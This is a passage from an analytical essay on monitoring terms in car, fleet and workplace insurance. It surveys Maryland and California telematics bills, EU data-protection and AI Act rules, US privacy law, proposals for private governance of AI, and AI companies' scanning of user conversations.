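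The bill passed the Senate 30–13 on 5 March 2026 but died in the House Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *MD SB351* (2026). A 2025 version passed the Senate 47–0, but a House committee rejected it too. The exemption therefore remains law.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2026), whose members sell about 67% of private car insurance in Maryland, opposed the bill. It told the House committee that companies selling only tracked policies would have to rebuild their business or leave the state. By its account, the six-month rule would have stopped insurers from setting a price after a short test drive, as most insurers in the state's survey do, and the bill would have barred them from dropping a customer whose data showed fraud or dangerous driving.

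The point about fraud is sound, and legislators could have addressed it with a narrow exception. The association also argued that tracking is voluntary even at a company that requires it, because anyone who objects can go to a traditional insurer. Most drivers in Maryland can do that today, but a driver whose only affordable quote comes from a company that requires tracking cannot.

### California's ban on using the data

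California restricts how car insurers can use driving data. Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires them to base premiums mainly on the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, in that order of importance. Regulations from 1989 define the safety record by the crashes and traffic convictions in the state's motor vehicle files. Insurers can therefore base premiums on how many miles a customer drives, but not on her braking, speed or phone use.

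Proposition 103 also gives drivers with clean records a discount of at least 20% and lets them buy this good driver policy from the insurer of their choice. A good driver in California can therefore refuse tracking without losing cover or paying more, which no other rule in this section guarantees.

The ban on use also worked when consent failed. General Motors sold the names, locations and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to the data brokers Verisk and LexisNexis between 2020 and 2024, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s* (2026). The state's investigators found that the sales had not raised Californians' premiums, probably because insurers there could not use the data. Some drivers in other states paid more. This case gives some support to Peppet's preference for banning the use of information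 over banning its disclosure.

The drawback is that careful drivers in California cannot earn a discount until their care shows in the official record, and nobody gets the safety benefit that Jin and Vasserman measured among volunteers. Insurers and some road safety groups have tried for years to change the rule.

### Assembly Bill 311

Their latest attempt was Assembly Bill 311, the California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026). It would have let drivers choose to have tracking data count as their safety record. Insurers could not have required tracking or penalised anyone who declined, and they would have needed the insurance commissioner's approval to offer a discount for joining. They would also have had to show the price of an equivalent policy without tracking next to any tracked price they advertised, so customers could see what refusing would cost.

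The bill also addressed some common complaints about scoring. It would have barred insurers from collecting the time of day, so night-shift workers would not have been penalised for their hours. Before the insurer set a price, a customer could have looked at her data and accepted the result, deleted it and tried again for at least 30 days, or left the programme.

Some of the bill's limits did not suit its purpose. The July version let insurers collect only the data they needed to judge speed, abrupt braking, full stops and frequent lane changes. Phone use was not included, although the bill's findings named it as an example of what tracking could measure. Damian Kevitt, whose charity Streets Are For Everyone sponsored the bill, told Capitol Weekly that it would encourage people to put their phones down. The bill also gave location as an example of data unrelated to safe driving, but an insurer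 can hardly compare a car's speed with the speed limit without knowing which road the car is on.

Supporters of the bill mainly argued that it would make roads safer. Kellie Montalvo, whose 21-year-old son died when a texting driver hit him, asked senators to pass it to save lives. Piedmont Exedra's *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data for potentially lower insurance* reports that the insurance industry had backed both studies Kevitt cited to the legislature. Jin and Vasserman's research is better evidence that tracked drivers have fewer crashes, though only while the device is in the car.

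The bill's authors also raised race, citing a 2022 study by William Cai and colleagues that found more speeding stops in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, even after adjusting for how fast people drove there. Tracking data on speeding showed no such link. If the police stop some people more often for the same driving, premiums based on tickets pass on that unfairness, and basing them on tracking could reduce it.

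Opponents doubted that scores would be any fairer. Becca Cramer of Privacy Rights Clearinghouse told senators that tracking companies use factors that correlate strongly with race and income. A ban on collecting times and places would have removed some of these factors. But the Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026) objected that insurers would not have had to test their scores for racial disparities and could have filed their formulas confidentially. Proposition 103 requires companies to publish everything that goes into a rate.

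The federation also warned that a tracked driver could lose her good driver discount after the first term, even if she had no crash or ticket. If the ordinary price were $2,000, her premium would rise 25%, from $1,600 to $2,000. She could have left the programme before then, but the bill did not specify how soon she would get the old discount back.

If many people with bad scores left the programme, the insurer would know that those who stayed were safer than average, and unravelling could start. California has an unusual safeguard against this, because its commissioner must approve rates in advance and could refuse a higher price for untracked drivers. However, unravelling would help insurers justify that higher price.

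The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill without a vote on 13 August 2026, which ended its chances for the year. Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* quotes Senator Roger Niello's view that cost was the likely reason. The insurance department had estimated that supervising the new programmes would require 14 more staff and cost $2.03 million in the first year and $3.90 million in the second. The department also opposed the bill because it feared insurers could avoid responsibility for what outside tracking companies did.

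The commissioner can add optional pricing factors by regulation, so California could allow tracking data without a new statute, according to the California Senate Insurance Committee's *Telematics, Auto Insurance, and California* (2025). That looks unlikely for now. Jane Kim won the November 2026 election for commissioner, according to CBS News' *California voters elect Jane Kim as insurance commissioner, AP projects* (2026). During the campaign, she said that she was sceptical and that data collection was the industry's biggest hurdle.

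### Terms that apply after a crash

Few laws deal directly with clauses that cut cover when a device stops recording, but general insurance law limits them. Compulsory cover usually stays in force despite such a clause, as it would have for Miss G, because its purpose is to pay the victim.

Britain's Insurance Act 2015 may also protect the rest of the cover. Under section 11, an insurer cannot rely on a customer's breach of a condition meant to reduce a risk if the customer shows that the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely. Suppose a lorry hits a parked car whose tracking box has a flat battery. The box could not have prevented the damage, so the owner has a strong argument. Someone who crashed while driving has a weaker one, because the insurer can reply that people drive more carefully with a working box and cite studies like Jin and Vasserman's.

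### When consent counts in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. One basis is consent, which must be freely given. Article 7(4) requires regulators and courts, when judging whether it was, to take "utmost account" of whether a company made a contract depend on consent to data use that was not necessary to perform the contract.

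This rule does not always prevent effective compulsion, because a company can rely on another legal basis. Article 6(1)(b) allows data use that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about Meta that "necessary" means objectively indispensable to a main purpose of the contract. A social network could hardly show this for personalised advertising. An insurer that sells cover whose price depends on driving has a much better case, because it cannot calculate the price without the data.

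Under the connected-car guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, an insurer can rely on consent for usage-based insurance only if drivers are able to choose an ordinary policy. Otherwise the consent is not free. The board also recommended giving insurers scores instead of raw driving data. An insurer that relies on contractual necessity does not face the same test of free choice, so a company that sells only black box policies has a strong incentive to choose that basis. It must still limit the data it collects, explain how it uses them and delete them when they are no longer needed.

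Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A small change in a premium probably does not have such effects, but cancelling a young driver's policy could well have them. The right has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the company must let the person contest the result before a human. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A firm that scores drivers for insurers could therefore have these duties itself.

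In 2025 the court also held that people are entitled to a clear account of how such a system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or a court weigh that claim. Insurers therefore have a harder time keeping their scoring secret in Europe than in most of the United States. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make more kinds of decisions automatically, as long as they tell people and offer human review.

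### Why employees usually cannot consent

Regulators are much stricter about consent at work. The European Data Protection Board said in its 2020 guidelines that employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse their employer, so consent cannot and should not be the legal basis for most monitoring. Exceptions are possible if refusing has no consequences at all. A form like the one Amazon's delivery drivers had to sign to keep their jobs would not count as free consent.

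Employers usually rely on a "legitimate interest" instead, which they must weigh against the worker's rights. In a 2017 opinion, national regulators considered a case much like American cab cameras, in which a transport company films the inside of every cab to improve its drivers' skills and saves the clip whenever a truck brakes suddenly. They concluded that the company's interest did not outweigh the intrusion of continuous filming, because it could use less intrusive means, such as automatic emergency braking or equipment that blocks phone use. ATRI's 2026 study linked automatic emergency braking to lower losses.

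This opinion is guidance, and a national regulator could accept a narrower system, such as one that warns the driver without saving video. An insurer's demand for cameras would give the company a business reason to install them, but the company would still have to explain why nothing less intrusive would do. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, also has a right to a say in any technology that monitors behaviour or performance, so drivers there can bargain over a camera without a union contract like the one at UPS.

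### What the order against General Motors covers

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it accused General Motors of misleading people into joining Smart Driver and of selling their data without consent. The FTC's order became final on 14 January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026).

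Besides the five-year ban on passing data to consumer reporting agencies, GM must let all US customers request a copy of their data and have it deleted. It must also let them opt out of the collection of driving data and, if the car has the technology, turn off precise location tracking. The FTC made some exceptions, such as for sending a car's location to emergency services.

California's own settlement, which GM agreed to in May 2026 subject to court approval, adds $12.75 million in penalties. GM has 180 days to delete the driving data it still holds, apart from data kept for some internal uses, unless customers expressly agree to let it keep their data. GM reportedly made about $20 million nationwide from selling data to the two brokers. The $220 million it later agreed to pay 36 other claimant states would be eleven times that.

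All of this punishes secrecy, but the FTC's announcement doesn't limit what an insurer may offer or demand in return for a driver's express consent. An insurer that openly made data sharing a condition of cover would be making the disclosure the FTC faulted GM for not making, and the driver might still have no affordable alternative. The order also binds only GM, and its ban on sales to consumer reporting agencies will end in 2031.

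### The EU's limits on the software

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call centre may not use software to detect which of its staff sound angry. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

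The ban hardly affects the usual cab camera. The act's introductory text says that emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and gives the detection of tiredness in professional drivers as an example. Phone use and tailgating are not emotions either. The ban probably does cover a camera that scores how irritable a driver looks.

The act puts most monitoring of workers on a list of "high-risk" uses rather than banning it. The list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or allocates tasks according to how they behave. An employer that uses such a system will have to tell workers and their representatives beforehand, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that rely on it and seriously affect them.

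These duties would have started in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other stand-alone uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the emotion ban stayed in force because the change rolled back nothing that already applied. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority.

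The act's high-risk list covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. The same AI-generated driving score would therefore be high-risk when a haulage firm uses it to discipline a driver, but not when an insurer uses it to price her personal car insurance. The act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple points formula may not count as AI, even if the camera that supplies its data does.

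Colorado went further on this point in 2025, when its insurance regulator extended a rule for life insurers to car and health insurers. The rule requires insurers to have a system for preventing outside data and algorithms from causing unfair racial discrimination. California's privacy agency, by contrast, removed insurance while drafting its 2025 rules on automated decisions, which cover jobs, pay, housing, lending and health care.

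California's Senate Bill 1315 would originally have stopped insurers from charging drivers more or refusing them cover because they did or did not use a self-driving system, according to the California Senate Insurance Committee's *Drive My Car Act* (2026). Two weeks later, the California Senate Transportation Committee's *Drive My Car Act* (2026) described a different version, under which car makers would notify insurers and the state of software updates.

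### Drivers and couriers who work through apps

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through an app, such as couriers and taxi drivers, even if they are self-employed. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect any data while she is not working or offering to work. Only a human may decide to suspend or close her account. Consent cannot override these limits, so there is no need to decide whether a courier was really free to agree. The US has no comparable national rule for truckers who fear that a camera will film them asleep.

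Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Some already had laws covering part of the subject. Spain's 2021 "rider law" presumes that food delivery couriers are employees and entitles workers' representatives to know how algorithms affect working conditions. Italy has required employers since 2022 to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. In a country that has missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot sue a private platform under the directive itself. She has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The European Commission can take the government to court for missing the deadline.

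### Monitoring at work in the United States

American employers can usually make monitoring a condition of the job, and most state laws on the subject require only that they disclose it. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require notice of various kinds of electronic monitoring. New Jersey fines employers who put a tracking device in a worker's vehicle without written notice, up to $1,000 the first time and $2,500 after that. But the New Jersey law covers only devices whose sole purpose is to track movement, so it might not cover a camera that also detects phone use.

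The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is stronger, because workers can sue under it. A company must get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, a fingerprint or a voiceprint. Damages are $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, and the state's highest court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a federal court in Illinois let a truck driver proceed with a claim against the maker of his cab camera, alleging that the camera scanned his face without the required consent.

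Cases about cameras in truck cabs usually depend on whether the software maps the driver's face or only detects that his head has turned. In 2024 the Illinois legislature limited damages to one award per person instead of one per scan. If a driver started his truck twice a day for 250 days and the camera scanned his face each time, the fleet's minimum damages for negligent violations would have been $500,000 before the change and would be $1,000 now.

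Even this act does not give workers a right to refuse. It accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment, an arrangement that European regulators reject. It also exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law, including insurers. An insurer can therefore require the camera while the fleet and the camera maker carry the legal risk of using it.

Newer state rules focus more on decisions than on recording. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has barred them from using it in ways that discriminate. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated employment decisions and require employers to keep related records for four years. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will also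 require larger businesses to notify workers before software replaces human judgement in significant decisions about them, and in some cases to let them opt out. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted how employers rely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss people.

Recording audio is riskier for employers than recording video, because California and several other states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. A driver may have signed a consent form, but the person he phones from the cab has not. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board held that federal labour law requires an employer to bargain with its workers' union before installing hidden cameras in the workplace. Truckers who own their vehicles and work as independent contractors do not have that bargaining right.

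### Why the Constitution rarely stops an insurer

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but only by the government. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a tracker to a suspect's car. An insurer that records the same journeys does not conduct a search in this sense, because it is a private company.

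The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's searches if the government is sufficiently involved in them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railways, including some that federal rules permitted but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged the testing and wanted the results. The Court still upheld the tests. A state that pushed insurers to track drivers and asked for the data could face the same argument, while a state that only let insurers offer discounts for tracking probably would not.

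Courts often uphold government monitoring when it is challenged. In 2016, a federal appeals court rejected truckers' claim that the federal rule on logging devices was an unreasonable search, because trucking is a heavily regulated industry. As a state agency, PEIA had to respect constitutional limits when it ran Go365, but it is unclear whether a court would have found a violation.

### How police get the data

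Once an insurer has a driver's data, police can get it without attaching a tracker to the car. They can ask the driver for permission, get a warrant, or send the insurer a subpoena, an order to hand over records that is much easier to obtain than a warrant. Federal financial privacy law allows insurers to comply with subpoenas. Insurers also give records to the authorities when they suspect a false claim, and opposing lawyers in a crash case can demand the data. Where the law permits the sale of driving data, an agency may be able to buy it.

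Subpoenas work because of the third-party doctrine, an old rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, ruling 5–4 that investigators had needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of a man's phone location records. It reasoned that people do not really choose to share these records, since phones create them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

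Months of trip records from a driving app reveal much the same things as phone location records, but *Carpenter* concerned only records held by phone companies and did not change the rules for most other business records. Prosecutors can argue that a driver who joined a tracking programme for a discount shared her journeys voluntarily. A driver who had no affordable policy without tracking could reply that her position was closer to that of a phone user, who has little choice about sharing location data. The test for effective compulsion could therefore affect whether police need a warrant.

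Legislators can decide who gets access to insurers' data without waiting for the courts. An early version of Assembly Bill 311 let insurers disclose a customer's data in response to a subpoena, but the July version required a warrant. The July version also barred government bodies from obtaining identifiable trip data and banned the use of any of the data for immigration enforcement. Insurers would have had to delete the data as soon as they had set a price, so they would usually have had little left to hand over. Many Maryland insurers keep the data for years.

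### Where each term stands

The table shows the legal status of the main monitoring terms in early December 2026. "No special rule" means that only general law applies, such as contract law or the ordinary review of insurance rates.

| Term | Forbidden | Allowed on conditions | No special rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for safe driving under tracking | California, except for mileage | Maryland, with notice if a discount ends; EU and Britain, under data protection law; Italy makes insurers offer a discount for a black box | Most other US states |
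| Higher price for refusing tracking | California, for driving behaviour | EU and Britain, under data protection law | Maryland and most other US states |
| Tracking as a condition of private car cover | Maryland, for insurers that also sell untracked policies; California, for good drivers | Maryland, for insurers that sell only tracked policies and say so; EU and Britain, under data protection law | Most other US states |
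| Reduced cover if the device was off | Cuts below the compulsory minimum, in Britain and many other places | Britain, if the fault could have made the loss more likely | Cover above the minimum in most US states |
| Camera or data link as a condition of fleet cover | – | EU and Britain, where the employer must justify monitoring its drivers | Most US states |
| AI camera as a condition of a job | EU, if it infers emotions without a medical or safety reason | EU, under data protection law now and the AI Act from December 2027; Illinois, with a written release for face scans; several states, with notice | Most other US states |
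| AI pricing of individual policies | California, if it uses driving behaviour | EU, for life and health insurance from December 2027; Colorado, with checks against racial discrimination | Car insurance under the EU AI Act, though the GDPR applies |
| Sale of a car maker's driving data to consumer reporting agencies | General Motors, until 2031 | General Motors after that, with express consent | Other car makers in states without a privacy law |

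## Arguments for and against governing AI through private contracts

The law leaves many monitoring terms to the companies that write them, and some researchers want to govern AI itself in a similar way, with insurers, auditors and large customers writing and enforcing the rules. They think legislatures are too slow or lack the technical knowledge. Most of these proposals apply to companies that build or use AI, but they could also affect ordinary people. An AI company can meet a safety standard by monitoring its users, just as a haulage firm can meet an insurer's condition by filming its drivers.

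### Who would decide what

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators and make AI companies hire one. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that would itself have to hire a regulator. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each private regulator would choose its own methods, such as analysing data from the cars to spot risky behaviour, and could lose its licence if it missed the target. An early version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, defines success.

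*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a voluntary scheme in which licensed private bodies would audit AI developers every year against safety standards that the bodies write themselves. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for injury or loss, over harm that users cause by misusing its models. A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer would lose this protection. If the government revoked a private body's licence, every developer it had certified would also lose the protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

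*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes using existing market pressures to govern AI. Insurers can charge more for risky systems, auditors can expose weaknesses, customers can refuse to buy, and investors can put their money elsewhere. The paper calls for companies to disclose facts about their AI in a standard form so that all four groups can judge it, but it does not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

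In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes scoring each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on outsiders, human control and quality of records. The system would get a certificate only if every score reached a minimum. If the minimum were 70, a hospital's system that scored 60 for human control would fail even if its other four scores were 95. Insurers would refuse to cover uncertified systems, and Saparning says this would make those systems "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable".

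| | What the government decides | What private bodies decide | What a company loses by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | The outcomes, and who gets a licence | Methods, tests and penalties | Its legal right to operate |
| Ball | Who gets a licence | Safety standards, and which developers meet them | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse |
| Tomei and colleagues | How far to support the market, for example with standard disclosures | Insurance prices, audit results, purchasing rules and investment | Cheaper insurance, and some customers and investors |
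| Saparning | Minimum scores, once laws adopt them | Whether to insure an uncertified system | Insurance |

Saparning proposes that insurers require the certificate in 2026 and 2027, and that legislators write it into law between 2027 and 2029. Insurers would therefore enforce the rule before any legislature had voted on it.

### Is uninsurable AI unusable?

Saparning's claim holds only if insurers refuse to cover uncertified systems and companies are unwilling to use AI without insurance.

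Some insurers have begun to examine a customer's AI systems and governance before they grant cover, much as a technical auditor would, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. But most cover for AI agents still comes from policies that do not mention AI, so no insurer has checked those agents.

The second is doubtful. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, although hardly any of that AI was explicitly insured. About 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. Companies without cover therefore seem to hesitate but often go ahead. Tech Policy Press suggests they could also set money aside for their own losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,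 predicts only that exclusions will slow adoption, which fits this evidence better.

Insurers can stop an activity when a law or contract requires insurance for it. A truck cannot legally carry freight between US states without liability cover, so an insurer's refusal can take it off the road. No general law requires a company to insure its chatbot, but a customer or lender might, and then an insurer's refusal could block that contract.

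An insurer may also refuse coverage for reasons that have little to do with safety. It might turn away a careful hospital only because the hospital uses the same AI model as a thousand other customers. Insurance News, an Australian trade publication, warns that this kind of shared risk can become uninsurable. A rule that treated "uninsurable" as "unsafe" would punish the hospital for using a popular model.

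### Insurers pay for losses but not for being watched

The first argument for private rules comes from Ben-Shahar and Logue, who note that insurers, unlike public agencies, pay for the accidents their rules fail to prevent.

However, the insurer's accounts leave out one of the main harms of monitoring. The insurer keeps the money when a camera prevents a $50,000 claim, but it pays nothing when the camera makes a driver miserable, unless the driver can get compensation.

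A formula that Tomei and colleagues use to value investments in AI helps to show when this matters:

Risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

E is the profit a company expects, σ measures how much that profit could vary, and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects its AI system to earn $10 million a year, with σ at $4 million and λ at 0.5. The system is then worth $8 million to the bank ($10 million − 0.5 × $4 million). An insurer or auditor proposes logging everything the bank's 1,000 employees do with the system. Logging would cost $300,000 a year and halve σ to $2 million, raising the system's value to $8.7 million, so the bank adopts logging.

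If each employee would give up $1,000 a year to avoid the logging, the logging costs them $1 million in total, more than the $700,000 the bank gains. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E includes only the company's own returns unless somebody deliberately adds the effects on others.

The bank would have to account for employees' feelings if they could easily leave. Keeping them would require raising wages by about $1,000 each, which would reduce the value to $7.7 million, and the bank would decide against logging. If they have nowhere else to go, the bank can log them without raising their pay. The claim that insurers choose good controls therefore depends on people being able to leave.

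### Speed and reasons

Private bodies can also change their rules faster than legislatures. Ball points out that several AI laws and proposals used technical thresholds to define which models they covered. Developers then learned to improve models with more training at a late stage, and many of the thresholds would not have covered the improved models. Hadfield and Clark describe an effort to set common rules for medical devices across countries that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years.

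Some of the delay in making public rules comes from steps that let people influence and contest them. A public agency usually publishes a draft, invites objections and explains its final choice, which people can challenge in court. Private bodies can skip all of this. They can also charge people to read their standards. To write their article, Hadfield and Clark bought fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, a private body, for about $2,500, and the licence forbade them to share the copies. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to European standards that EU law accepts as a way to show compliance. The ruling does not cover standards mentioned only in an insurer's contract.

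Secrecy matters less when everyone agrees on the aim. Hadfield and Clark give the example of steam boilers, which used to explode on riverboats. The Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for them in 1836, and the aim of preventing explosions did not need a vote. By contrast, a technical standard for AI can list statistical measures of bias, but people disagree about which differences between groups are unfair, and courts and elected bodies normally settle such disputes.

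Monitoring terms usually involve both technical and moral decisions. Engineers can work out how reliably a camera detects a phone. But whether a manager may watch a driver resting in his bunk is a question about what people owe each other, and an underwriter won't answer it any better by answering it quickly.

Hadfield and Clark call this problem a "democratic deficit" and propose to solve it by having governments set the outcomes that private regulators must achieve. This works only if those outcomes include the interests of the people being monitored. If a government requires only that truck crashes stay below a certain rate, one regulator could meet the target with automatic brakes and another by filming drivers all day. Both would keep their licences, and trucking companies would hire whichever was cheaper. To protect drivers, the government would also have to limit filming.

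Governments would have to check the private regulators, and Hadfield and Clark admit that governments have done this badly before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies that rated the safety of investments had no formal government oversight. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and inspectors repeatedly warned that the regulator's supervision was inadequate before two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

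### Who gets to go elsewhere

The third argument for private rules is that people can escape a bad one by choosing another company, but in most of these proposals the AI company chooses the regulator. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators for facial recognition. Some check the training data, some test the results statistically, and one uses jury-like panels. A company that sells facial recognition would choose between them based on cost and the countries where each is licensed. The people whose faces are scanned would have no say in that choice, and their protection would depend on what their government required.

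The same is true of Ball's scheme. Suppose a criminal uses a certified AI model to empty a pensioner's bank account. The developer agreed to audits in return for legal protection. The pensioner was not part of that agreement, but because of it she cannot sue the developer in tort unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. She can still sue the criminal, but he may never be found.

Ball defends this by comparing AI to the telephone, since victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Ball also notes that only about half of the compensation from US injury lawsuits reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. These are reasonable arguments for replacing lawsuits with something better, but the pensioner would get nothing in place of hers. People injured by vaccines in the United States, by contrast, can apply to a public compensation fund.

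Even customers who do the choosing themselves cannot escape a term that is compulsory in effect.

### The case for legal safeguards

Opponents of private rules can argue that a rule which binds people like a law should come with a law's safeguards. On this view, people should be able to read the rule, whoever makes it should give reasons, someone independent should hear complaints, and it should apply equally to people in the same position.

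Contracts often provide some of these protections. Miss G could take her complaint about a black box to an ombudsman, and Maryland insurers must explain which part of a tracking score raised a premium. Equal treatment is the hardest to get from a contract. A large trucking company can negotiate away a camera condition by paying more of its own claims, while a driver with one truck has to accept it.

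Defenders can reply that contracts vary and are easy to reverse, whereas a bad statute can last for decades. In ATRI's survey, only about a third of insurers required road-facing cameras. Cover Whale stopped requiring driver-facing cameras, and West Virginia's public insurer dropped its Go365 penalties within a month.

This is a good reply as long as companies decide separately. It is weaker when they copy one another, which some proposals for AI insurance would encourage. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to promote standard policy wording and perhaps to make certain AI standards a minimum requirement for cover. Shared wording would spare customers disputes over what a policy means, but it would also make it harder to find an insurer with different conditions.

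Trout wants the leading AI developers to share a single specialised insurer, which would leave them no alternative. If that insurer required them to scan their users' conversations, users of all the leading AI products would face the same rule.

Another reply is that American insurers already answer to the public, because they must file many of their rates and policy forms with state regulators. They are therefore supervised more closely than most companies that write monitoring terms. But regulators mainly check whether a rate is adequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory, and a rate can pass all three tests even if policyholders hate the monitoring it is based on. Specialised insurers that cover unusual risks are largely exempt from filing. State regulators have also approved most of the AI exclusions that insurers filed, so public review does not necessarily change what insurers want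 to do. When a corporate customer such as Amazon sets the monitoring term, there is no insurance rate to file with regulators.

The demand for safeguards is also hard to meet when no single company created the requirement. If twenty insurers independently decide to require a camera, drivers face something like a law that nobody made. It seems unfair to ask any one insurer to hold a public hearing, since it controls only its own policies. The duty to explain and review the term would have to fall on a regulator, which can see when most of the market has adopted it.

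### One camera rule from three sources

Suppose a rule says that a camera must film every truck driver while the truck is moving, and that software must report phone use to the employer. The same rule could come from a statute, from every insurer, or from one customer that provides most of the region's freight.

| | Statute | Every insurer | One dominant customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the rule | Anyone | Fleets and their brokers; drivers see only their employer's version | The customer's suppliers, and drivers when they sign |
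| Who can contest it | Voters, trade bodies and unions before it passes; drivers in court afterwards | Each fleet, with its own insurer | Suppliers, who risk losing the work |
| What refusal costs a driver | His trade | His trade, unless a fleet that pays its own claims will hire him | The customer's work |
| Who can end it | Legislators or a court | Each insurer, for its own policies | The customer |

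A driver who earns $1,300 a week and refuses AI monitoring loses that income until he finds other work, whether a statute or the insurance market keeps him out of the cab. He can read a statute, lobby against it and challenge it in court, but he has no comparable way to fight the insurers. Even if he persuades one of them to drop the rule, he still has to find a fleet that uses that insurer.

Refusing the dominant customer's camera rule costs the driver less. If other freight pays $1,150 a week, $150 less than the customer's, he would give up $7,800 a year to avoid the camera. Many drivers could not afford that, but some would accept the loss. But he has the least chance of changing this rule, since the customer owes him no explanation and may not employ him. Tomei and colleagues describe the purchasing rules of companies such as Walmart and Apple as regulation in practice, because suppliers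 worldwide adapt to them. They also note that the cost of meeting the US military's purchasing rules can keep smaller suppliers out.

Requiring AI monitoring by statute has drawbacks too. Truckers challenged the federal rule on electronic logging devices in court and lost, so a right to be heard may not change the outcome. A legislature might also keep a rule requiring cameras for years after better technology made it pointless.

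Defenders of insurers might argue that a term every insurer uses has passed a test that statutes don't face, because each insurer has checked it against its own claims. That would be strong evidence for the term if they had all done so. But if twenty insurers copied it from the same standard form, their agreement reflects only one judgement, and a driver can't tell whether that happened.

### When AI companies scan conversations

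Like insurance contracts, chatbot terms of use can bring monitoring with them, since users agree to let the company check what they write. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, state that the company monitors and enforces its rules, with privacy safeguards and review processes. A user who breaks the rules can lose access.

OpenAI passes some conversations to law enforcement, and announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of the figure. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that there is no earlier figure to compare it with, though OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027.

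*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported two users of its chatbot, Claude, within about six weeks. On a Friday in August, one of them wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned his account and told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

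The other user, a 30-year-old woman in Florida, told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, software flagged the messages, staff read them and Anthropic contacted the police, though the company had not confirmed the case (Tech Times UK (2026), *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?*). The woman said she used Claude as a diary. She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins (2026), *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

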